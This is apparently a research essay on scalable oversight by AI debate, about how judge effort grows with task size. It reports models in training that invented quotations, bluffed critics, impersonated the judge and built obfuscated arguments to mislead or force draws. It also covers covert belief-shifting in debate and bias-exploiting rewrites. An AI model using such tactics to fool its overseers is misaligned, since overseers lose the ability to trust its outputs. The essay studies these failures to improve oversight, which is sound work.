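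Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that claim rose only from 50.6% to 58.4% (p = 1.0), which is no evidence of an effect, although they write that the benefit carried over. If judges don't apply what they learn about one claim to related claims, a large question made up of many such claims could need a separate debate for each.

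### When one check can decide the whole

How the judge's effort grows depends more on whether a local check, which inspects one small part, can decide the whole question than on whether the judge lacks information or ability. For example, a question about a novel the judge cannot see may be settled by one sentence or require a count across every chapter. The same range exists when the judge can see the whole text, since the answer to a question about a contract may depend on one clause or on the combined effect of fifty.

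The expectations below come from reasoning about the theory, and nobody has measured them. They assume that the debaters can find the decisive point and that the judge assesses it correctly.

| What the question requires | What the judge has to check | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage | One passage that settles the question | Constant reading and judgment; logarithmic length of the address |
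| Tracing a calculation | One disputed step | Constant number of judgments; logarithmic number of bits |
| Weighing many considerations, with no agreed rule | Every consideration, and perhaps how they interact | Proportional to their number, or faster |

**Finding a passage.** When one sentence decides the answer, a longer text should add to the judge's work only by lengthening the reference to that sentence's location. The work will grow faster if longer texts also contain more exceptions and cross-references that the judge has to look up.

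**Tracing a calculation.** This is the type of task that cross-examination handles, but the debate format matters as much as the task. If debaters argue in ordinary prose without committing to a list of steps, the judge may have to follow the whole calculation, and effort then grows in proportion to its length. The maths and logic debates of 2024 had this free form, so a steep rise in judge effort with task size would not have refuted the theory.

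**Weighing many considerations.** Suppose debaters are arguing about whether a town should build a bridge. They raise its cost, the time it would save drivers, the noise and the effect on a fishing ground. Every fact on both sides can be true and the conclusion can still be wrong, because one side has given the noise too little weight. The opponent then has no false statement to point to. A judge with no rule for combining the considerations has to look at every one, so a hundred take about ten times as much work as ten. If the importance of each depends on the others, the judge may also have to compare pairs. Ten considerations form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

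The judge's work can shrink again if both sides accept a common scale. Once the town has agreed to value every effect in money, the decision becomes a sum, and the debaters can narrow their dispute to one entry. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues would then apply, because the rule for the verdict could be written as a circuit. But agreeing on the scale may be the hardest part of the question, in which case the difficulty has only shifted to that step.

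Debaters could instead present only their two or three strongest considerations. That would keep the judge's effort constant, but a conclusion that rests on many small points would lose to one that rests on a single striking point. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tension in debate, which rewards models for persuading the judge even though persuasion may not lead to the truth. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines the limits of debate without a fixed structure.

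Many datasets mix these types. An MMLU question may require recalling a fact or deriving an answer, and a COVID-19 claim may depend on one sentence in one paper or on the balance of evidence across a whole literature. Researchers would have to sort the questions by type one at a time, ideally before seeing how much effort the judges spent.

### How pooling can create or hide a trend

An experimenter who averages over all tasks without sorting them this way can get almost any curve. In the invented example below, a judge answers two types of question about documents of three lengths, and the experimenter counts the checks the judge needs to reach a set accuracy. The two collections contain different proportions of each question type.

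| Collection | Pages | Share of weighing questions | Checks per passage question | Checks per weighing question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| A | 100 | 50% | 2 | 10 | 6.0 |
| A | 1,000 | 80% | 2 | 10 | 8.4 |
| B | 10 | 50% | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |
| B | 100 | 20% | 2 | 12 | 4.0 |
| B | 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 22 | 4.0 |

In collection A, neither type of question takes more effort as the documents get longer. But the longer documents come with more weighing questions, so the average rises by 2.4 checks with each tenfold increase in length, which looks like logarithmic growth. The experimenter would report that the result confirms the theory, when the growth is due entirely to the choice of questions.

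In Collection B, weighing questions take nearly four times as many checks at 1,000 pages as at 10. The average number of checks stays the same because these questions also become rarer. This could easily happen by accident, since writing a question about one passage in a very long document is much less work than writing one about the whole document.

Pooling the nine tasks of 2024 in this way would be risky. QuALITY texts are longer than BoolQ articles, but Kenton and colleagues note another difference: models probably know many of the facts in BoolQ already, whereas they know little about the QuALITY stories. A judge who needed less evidence for BoolQ might therefore have remembered the answer. To measure how judge effort grows with size, an experimenter has to vary the size within one type of question, or at least keep the proportions of the types the same at every size.

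## How the judge's skill changes the result

Even when all the questions are of one type, the effort a debate takes depends on who is judging. In the theory, the judge checks a single step and always gets it right, but real judges sometimes make mistakes and can solve some problems without any debate. Their accuracy in checking steps and their ability to solve problems alone can both vary with task size, so an experimenter who doesn't measure them may mistake a change in the judge's performance for a property of debate.

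### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers five pairs of models on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem. A stronger model proposes a solution, another copy of it acts as critic, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer argues for its own solution without a critic. The code tasks are competition programming problems. The logic tasks are ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

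The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in points out of 100. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code, when it reached a correct verdict.

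| Task | Debater; judge | Solved alone (debater; judge) | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B; Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%; 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%; 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6; Opus 4.5 | 60.5%; 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%; 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
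| Code | Qwen3.5-35B; Qwen3-4B | 65.2%; 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows are not statistically significant. Plain accuracy rose less than macro-F1 in the other three pairs, by 7.6 to 10.9 points.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the objection. Five pairs are too few to show which difference matters more. Another language model decided which verdicts involved real checking, and nobody compared its labels with a person's.

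The latest version of the study adds hard maths problems for the three code pairs. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy for two of the pairs, by 5.0 points for the gpt-oss pair and 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair. But the gpt-oss judge did about as well when it saw the proposed solution without any arguments (a macro-F1 of 75.0, compared with 74.6 after debate). Consultancy lowered its score to 68.2, so debate seems only to have offset the harm of hearing one side.

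In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. The larger Qwen pair used about 60,000 tokens per programming problem with rebuttals and 31,000 without.

A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also judged the larger Qwen pair's code transcripts. It scored 83.7 after debate, almost the same as the weaker judge's 83.3, but after consultancy it scored 80.5 and the weaker judge 69.2. Debate's advantage therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, although the debates were identical. If an experimenter used a stronger judge for larger tasks, debate could appear to stop helping as tasks grow.

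### A three-node test of a large problem

The programming problem "Construct a tree" shows how a critic can reduce a large problem to one small check. The program must build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given target, where a node's subtree is that node and everything below it. The smallest possible total comes from a star, in which every other node is directly below the root. The root's subtree then has size *n* and the other *n* – 1 subtrees have size 1, for a total of 2*n* – 1. The proposer's program rejected only targets below *n*, so it accepted some that no tree can reach.

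Without a critic, the judge traced the three sample inputs and a tree with two nodes, then approved a program that failed six of its ten hidden tests. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with *n* nodes needs a total of at least 2*n* – 1. The judge worked out this minimum for itself and tried a tree with three nodes, a test that neither debater had run. Three nodes need a total of at least 5, so targets of 3 and 4 are impossible. The program accepted an impossible target and built a tree with a total of 5.

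The program has to work for much larger trees, but the judge needed only three nodes to refute it. The critic had narrowed the dispute to one line of code, much as cross-examination narrows a dispute to one gate. This works only for refuting a program. No single test can show that a program is correct, so when it is, the judge has to rely on the critic's failure to find a counterexample.

Judges also got checks of this size wrong. In "Blocked Points", a very short program printed 4 instead of the correct 1 for the input 0. The critic named this input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

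The opposite happened in "Two Teams". The proposer and the critic both said, correctly, that the program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it because of a supposed bug when a variable equalled –1. The line above the one it cited ruled that case out. An experimenter therefore has to include both flawed and sound steps to measure a judge's error rate.

### A critic that is free to agree

This critic first forms its own view of the solution and may endorse it, unlike the debaters in most experiments. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this is a grader with extra scaffolding rather than an adversarial debate, and that oversight research needs to test debaters who are trying to beat each other.

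The team agreed that its format is collaborative. It had let the critic choose a side so that the comparison with consultancy would be fair, since the consultant could also argue for the answer it believed. The team plans to train models under both collaborative and zero-sum rules.

This objection matters for judge effort because a judge with an honest and capable critic can copy the critic's verdict. In the pairs that improved, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics' scores. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that much of the judging was copying without checking. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

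A judge that copies the critic does about the same small amount of work on a problem of any size, and it would remain accurate as long as the critic stayed honest. Under the theory's stronger guarantee, the judge reaches the right verdict even when one side is trying to deceive it.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues showed their debates to both people and language models. They analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate for people who judged alone and for models given no instructions about what to believe.

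| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of the models already answered correctly and had little room to improve, while by design about half the people started with a false belief.

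To make the comparison closer, the researchers instructed some judge models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. When the assigned belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. A model told to hold a false belief may stay in character, whereas a person who really holds one may want to find out the truth.

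A model is a poor substitute for a human judge unless an experimenter has shown that the two respond to debate in the same way. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, an experiment on these topics would mostly measure how much debate a judge needs when it already knows the answer. Models could still be useful for choosing task sizes and evidence budgets cheaply, but people would need to judge a sample at every size, because agreement between the two groups on small tasks might not hold on large ones.

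People also make systematic errors. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story they had not read. In most of the debates, a language model had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. These changes shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

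The effect of ordinary debating style may be smaller. The researchers used only four stories and kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. But asking more people is unlikely to remove this kind of error, because they would all read the same jargon. The earlier theory of unreliable judges covers answers that vary at random, and those errors tend to cancel out over many judgments.

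Voting seems to help less when judges share the same errors. Combining verdicts helped considerably in the story debates. In Carro and colleagues' data, where many judges had started with the same false belief, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, compared with about 61% for individual judgments.

### When another round helps

In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested the value of a rebuttal with two versions of the same judge. The standard version could reason at length and solved about 67% of the maths problems on its own. To make the weaker version, the researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it would have to rely on the debaters.

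The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when it read a solution, a critique and a rebuttal. They were less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. With the rebuttal, the trained model solved nearly as many problems as it did with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

The weakened judge may have needed the extra turn because the critic learned to bluff during training. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold type and capital letters, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. With a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although the solver also used capitals and accusations.

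Software could catch the invented quotations by searching the solution for the quoted words, as in the story debates. The judge might then get some of the benefit of a rebuttal without reading one.

Rebuttals made no difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, probably because the critic wasn't trained to win and was free to agree, so the proposer had fewer false accusations to answer. The debaters in the 2024 experiments, which found three rounds no better than one, were also untrained. An extra round therefore seems most useful when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to mislead, though no experiment has varied both the judge's strength and the critic's training.

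The training runs also show that falling effort can be a warning sign. When the model trained without a critic, it learned to impersonate the judge and use authoritative language. Over the same period, the standard judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A researcher who counted only the judge's tokens would have recorded an 83% reduction in effort and missed that the model was increasingly fooling the judge.

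In this experiment, a judge that finds a real flaw may still have more work to do, because it must decide whether the final answer is correct, and a flawed solution can end in the right answer. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge may then have to solve the problem itself. In cross-examination, by contrast, one invalid step is enough to decide the verdict. An experimenter who wants to test the theory should therefore ask the judge whether the disputed step is valid, and let that decide the winner. Otherwise the judge's effort could grow with the length of the whole solution.

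### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

Jiang and colleagues tested a format that requires less of a weak judge. They used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two expert models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each expert had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could switch to the other's answer. The judges were right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% when they read two independent cases, and 62.1% with disagreement resolution.

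The researchers compared judges of different ability using one pair of experts. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. This suggests that a judge needs a certain level of skill to learn anything from experts who contradict each other.

The judge did very little in the collaborative format. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The judge's effort could stay constant whatever the task size because the experts had already made the decision. If both experts settled on a wrong answer, nobody was left to object. Jiang and colleagues assume that experts are generally honest and say that neither format protects against a fundamentally dishonest expert.

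After debate, the judges were right about half the time, as they would be if they chose between the experts' answers at random. Always trusting the better expert in each pair would make them right 64.6% of the time, more often than disagreement resolution did, but they would have to know which expert was better.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of ability gaps between debater and judge by having models of many different strengths play both roles. It measured general ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win ten games out of eleven. The experiments used four sets of only 20 questions each. On three sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. On the fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference to performance in either role.

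Engels and colleagues estimate from fitted trends that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the overseen model is 400 points stronger than the judge, compared with 50% for a judge choosing at random. The estimate allows for intermediate models that help bridge the gap. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and trained debaters might help a weak judge more. But if the estimate is roughly right, a judge can be too weak for extra debate to make much difference.

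Engels and colleagues also propose that performance at any such task has two plateaus, and rises with general ability only between them. On the lower plateau, a player is incompetent and small improvements in ability don't help. On the upper one, the player has mastered the task and further improvement makes no difference. They observed all three stages in a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding to a total and try to be the one to reach 21.

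### How skill can look like scaling

The same judge can be at different stages on tasks of different sizes. A strong judge may solve small tasks unaided, need a debate for medium ones, and be unable to follow a debate about the largest. The judge's effort would then rise with task size even if judging a debate took the same effort at every size.

The invented example below shows two ways this could happen. In the second and third columns, a judge reads a debate only when they can't solve the problem alone, and then always needs ten minutes. In the last two columns, separate judges each check one disputed step and decide by majority vote. Their errors are independent, and they make more of them on large tasks because the steps contain longer expressions.

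| Steps in the task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Average minutes spent on the debate | Chance of judging one step correctly | Votes needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 90% | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 256 | 50% | 5 | 80% | 5 |
| 4,096 | 10% | 9 | 70% | 9 |

In both cases, effort rises by four units each time the task becomes 16 times as large. In one case, judging a debate takes ten minutes at every size, and the average rises only because the judge needs the debate more often on larger tasks. In the other, each judge always checks one step, and the number of votes rises because the judges become less reliable as tasks grow. An experimenter would see logarithmic growth in both cases and might wrongly credit it to debate.

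Measuring direct-answering scores at every size would reveal the first problem. On questions with two possible answers, a judge who knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 75%. In the example, the scores would be 95%, 75% and 55%, clearly showing that the judge's need for help changes with size. The simplest solution is to choose tasks that the judge can barely do alone at any size, so that direct-answering scores stay near chance.

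If that isn't possible, the experimenter could analyse only the problems that judges fail to solve unaided. A model can answer each problem directly and then judge the debate in a fresh session. Human judges would have to be split into two groups, one answering directly and the other judging the debates, because a person who has already tried a problem will remember it. One drawback of this method is that the few small problems a strong judge can't solve may be unusual in other ways.

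To measure errors on single steps, the experimenter could take steps from tasks of every size, introduce a mistake into half of them, and show each one to judges with the rule it should follow and the inputs it depends on. An error rate that is the same at every size can't explain a rise in effort. If the rate increases with size, the experimenter can calculate how many votes that increase alone would require and compare the result with the growth in effort seen in the debates. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it gives too low a number when judges tend to make the same mistakes.

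Some judges should also see the debaters' arguments alongside the same steps. If they make more errors than judges who see only the steps, the arguments are misleading them. A judge who checks isolated steps well might still be swayed by a confident critic who invents a quotation.

These measurements also show which task sizes are useful for testing the theory. If judges can solve nearly every problem of a given size alone, measuring their effort reveals little about debate. No amount of debate will bring judges to the target accuracy at sizes where they do no better than chance on single steps. The growth curve is informative only between these two extremes, and the experimenter has to use the same judges for every size in that range.

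## Errors that neither debater can locate

Even a judge who never misjudges a step has to know which step to check. In cross-examination, the opponent points to that step, and the logarithmic bound depends on this. If the opponent knows an argument is wrong but can't say where, the judge may have to search the whole argument, which takes longer for longer arguments. This is the main reason to think judge effort could grow faster than the logarithm of task size.

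Researchers use the term "obfuscated argument" for a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can locate the flaw, not even the one who wrote it.

### Human debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics puzzles, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Only the debaters understood the physics. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

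Dishonest debaters could avoid awkward questions or change the meaning of a word they had used. To prevent this, the researchers made debaters list their claims and argue about one at a time. When an earlier statement needed clarifying, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead of the debater. These rules dealt with evasion and ambiguity but not with obfuscated arguments.

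Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct an argument whose error neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice has to defend a false answer. She picks a related claim that neither she nor Bob can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts the claim and also asserts that her answer follows from it. Because her answer is false, the first assertion is wrong if the claim is false, and the second is wrong if the claim is true. Bob can't tell which one is wrong. Alice can then split each assertion in the same way. In their formal logic version, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false.

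In the prime-counting game, Bob found one false number among 1,024 in ten halvings because he could count the primes in each half himself. Here he has to guess at every split, so his chance of reaching the false statement is 1 in 1,024.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If he could reliably identify a false statement at every split, he could factor the number, which nobody is known to have done.

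### Why the honest debater had no good answer

An expert may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which step of an unfamiliar argument for it is wrong. The experts in these debates relied on concepts and instincts built up over many physics problems. Alice's argument took a different approach, so those instincts were little help. Bob could honestly say only that each step had a small chance of being false.

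A dishonest debater can also claim that a correct argument contains an error they can't locate. Whether or not there is an error, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other says is wrong somewhere. Almost any step the judge checks will be fine. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate (2025)* describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

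Bob could try to persuade the judge that Alice's kind of argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano think this would work for RSA-2048, because Bob can explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that they exist. In physics, Bob's only reason might be that the approach feels messy, which is hard to prove to a layperson.

Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 parts. At the final steps, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (nearly 100% against 96%). To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step.

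Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied, but they don't show how often these arguments would win, and they give no win rates by length. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically", so an expert new to the arguments might have found some of them.

### One wrong step in a hundred

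Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. If Bob knows which one, he names it and the judge checks it. If he knows only that there is an error, he can do no better than pick steps at random. The judge then needs 50.5 checks on average to find the error, and 90 checks for a 90% chance of finding it.

| Steps in the argument | Checks if Bob can name the error | Bits needed to name it | Average checks if nobody can | Checks for a 90% chance of finding it |
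|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 50.5 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 500.5 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14 | 5,000.5 | 9,000 |

When neither debater can locate the error, the judge needs ten times as many checks for a task with ten times as many steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem on debate query complexity, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error.

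Real judges would need even more checks because they sometimes reject sound steps. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of correct 100-step arguments, and about ten false alarms in a correct 1,000-step argument. Taking several votes on each step would help, but longer arguments need more votes per step, so the total effort grows slightly faster than the argument's length.

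An argument's length is a problem only when a single error can overturn the conclusion. If a tenth of the steps are wrong, a random search for an error finds one in about ten checks, whether the argument has 100 steps or 10,000. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted when an argument is short enough to search or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still describes the search for a remedy as an active area of research.

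### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is to make Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this approach in doubly-efficient debate, their 2023 form of cross-examination, which keeps the number of human judgments constant. Bob looks for a wrong step by predicting what a human would say about each one. Alice can't hide an error behind a hard subproblem, because she has to write out the solution to that too. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to carry out the argument, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

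The number of judgments stays constant only if the argument is short enough to write out in full, the debaters are very good at predicting human judgments, and small shifts in those judgments don't change the conclusion much.

The length condition may rule out many of the problems people want help with. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI's own calculation can be short while the version people can check is far too long to produce. If the AI needs 1,000 steps and the human version needs the cube of that, Alice has to write a billion steps. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, and the obfuscation problem would return.

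The condition on small shifts matters when human answers vary. The number of judgments in the guarantee grows with the square of the sensitivity constant, which measures how strongly a change in individual judgments affects the final answer. If a conclusion needs 100 separate judgments to all come out right, lowering each one's probability from 100% to 99.99% lowers the conclusion's probability by almost 1%, about a hundred times as much. The constant is then about 100, and the number of judgments in the guarantee is 10,000 times as large as with a constant of 1. For a chain like this, that number grows with the square of the number of steps, so it exceeds the number needed to check every step. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the protocol saves work only if the constant is well below the square root of the number of steps.

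### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate takes a different approach, in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the protocol, in which Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
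3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Together they imply a new probability for the claim above them.
4. Alice gains points if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. A larger difference is worth more.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgment and whether she predicted the direction.

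The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds are worth more, so if Bob lies for a while, an honest Alice can make up her losses when he is caught.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and for simplicity Alice presents them all at once. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being right. If Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is right and loses 0.99 points in the one case where it is wrong. Her average gain is zero, so she can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

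Bob therefore has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving, who helped develop debate and this protocol, describes the requirement as "B knows what A knows". Two copies of the same model might meet it, especially if Bob can see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to hide errors in ways Bob can't allow for.

Bob's estimates also take a lot of computation. The bound on his computation includes a factor of about 1,500 with three subclaims per level and about 11 billion with ten, so Alice has to split claims into small groups of subclaims. The proof shows that good estimates exist within this bound, but its procedure for constructing them needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimates some other way.

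### What stability means

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion. The stability parameter ρ (rho) measures how much the doubt can grow. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, however the errors are combined.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, one wrong step is enough to invalidate the proof, so ρ is 100.

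Bob can defeat a correct but unstable proof by giving each step a 99% chance of being correct, just as he would if the proof contained an error that neither debater can locate. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both. False arguments fail whether or not they are stable, so the protocol is safe, but it is sometimes unhelpful because it rejects correct proofs that are unstable. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

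Each debate ends in one human judgment, but training needs on the order of ρ raised to the number of levels in debates before the rewards carry a useful signal. The table compares two invented arguments. In one, any two of three subclaims are enough to support the claim above them, so ρ is 1.5. In the other, all three are essential, so ρ is 3.

| Levels | Claims at the bottom | Debates if any two of three are enough | Debates if all three are essential |
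|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 3 | 27 |
| 6 | 729 | 11 | 729 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 38 | 19,683 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only how the number of debates grows. For the fragile argument, it grows in proportion to the argument's size. For the robust one, it grows by half each time the size triples, which is far slower but still faster than logarithmic growth. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong.

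### When the verdict is right and the debate still misleads

Debaters can also influence the judge in a way that no single step reveals, even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice proves that it is, but she chooses her evidence so that the judge also comes to believe that poor maintenance is to blame, though nobody had asked about the cause.

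In one version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice reports a probability at every step. If she shifts each report by too little for Bob to challenge successfully, her chance of winning hardly changes, but over many steps the shifts can reveal a lot about a hidden fact or belief.

A partial remedy lets Bob challenge the average shift over a series of recent steps. With 100 steps in the series, the judge can detect a shift a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single step. But the judge then has to examine all 100 steps, so the work grows with the square of the precision required. The result is theoretical and doesn't concern obfuscated arguments, since the verdicts are correct, but it means that the logarithmic bound covers only the effort needed to reach a correct verdict. Controlling what else the judge takes from a debate could require much more effort.

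### Has anyone tested for this?

In a 2025 online discussion, Irving wrote that experiments since the original debates had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Irving also praised the 2020 experiments for holding debate to a high standard of efficacy. Later studies have mostly tested whether debate beats a baseline such as consultancy. Debate can beat a baseline and still fail on the small share of questions for which someone has built an obfuscated argument.

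The numbers support Irving's view. If honest debaters won 85% of debates about short arguments and 75% of debates about long ones, an experimenter would need about 250 debates at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest set of human debates about stories had 154, all about texts of similar length. Honest debaters who lost debates like these had usually chosen their evidence poorly, a mistake that better debaters could avoid.

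No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested obfuscated arguments directly. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closest by training small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate about QuALITY stories. The training failed. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

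Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. But their main model had only a billion parameters, and they updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in a 100-iteration run. A larger model with more training might learn to play. They also acknowledge that they used shallow arguments, built no test set with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol is hard to train, but it does not show whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

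The 2026 maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues used much stronger models and problems with known answers, but it tested whether the solver learned to exploit the judge, not whether critics became worse at locating errors as solutions grew longer.

### Measurements that would reveal the problem

If obfuscated arguments matter in practice, honest debaters should lose more often as arguments get longer if the judge's budget stays the same. With five random checks, a judge has a 5% chance of finding a single error among 100 steps and a 0.5% chance among 1,000. If judges can keep checking until they reach a set accuracy, the number of checks should rise roughly in proportion to the argument's length.

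Both trends could have other causes, such as judges who get tired or lose track of long arguments. An experimenter could distinguish these causes from the difficulty of locating the error by telling some honest debaters which step is wrong. If these debaters win equally often at every argument length while uninformed debaters lose more often as arguments get longer, the problem is locating the error. If both groups get worse, the judge or the debate format is at least part of the cause.

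The experimenter should also ask honest debaters privately, before each debate, whether the argument is wrong and which step is wrong. Debaters facing an obfuscated argument would answer the first question correctly but do little better than chance on the second. Some of the arguments should be sound, because otherwise a debater who always alleges an error would seem to have detected every flaw.

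The dishonest debater must not know where the error is either, because the honest debater might find it by noticing which step the opponent avoids. Products of two large primes would make suitable test material. The experimenter can choose the primes and so knows which range of possible factors contains one, while both debaters know only that a factor exists.

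## Comparing the studies on one scale and testing the curve

Nearly every debate experiment used tasks of a single size, but three related experiments varied the size. Perez and colleagues grouped exam passages by length. In *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), language models debate whether news stories of different lengths are fake. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* measures the work a program does to check one AI system's answer, with no second debater.

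The table lists these experiments alongside the main debate studies. It includes *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (August 2026), in which a judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the April 2026 experiment with invented worlds and a fact-checking model. Where a study compared several conditions, the table gives its accuracy under debate.

| Study | Task size | Size varied? | Judge's effort | Who set it | Judge | Accuracy | Checked evidence? |
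|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
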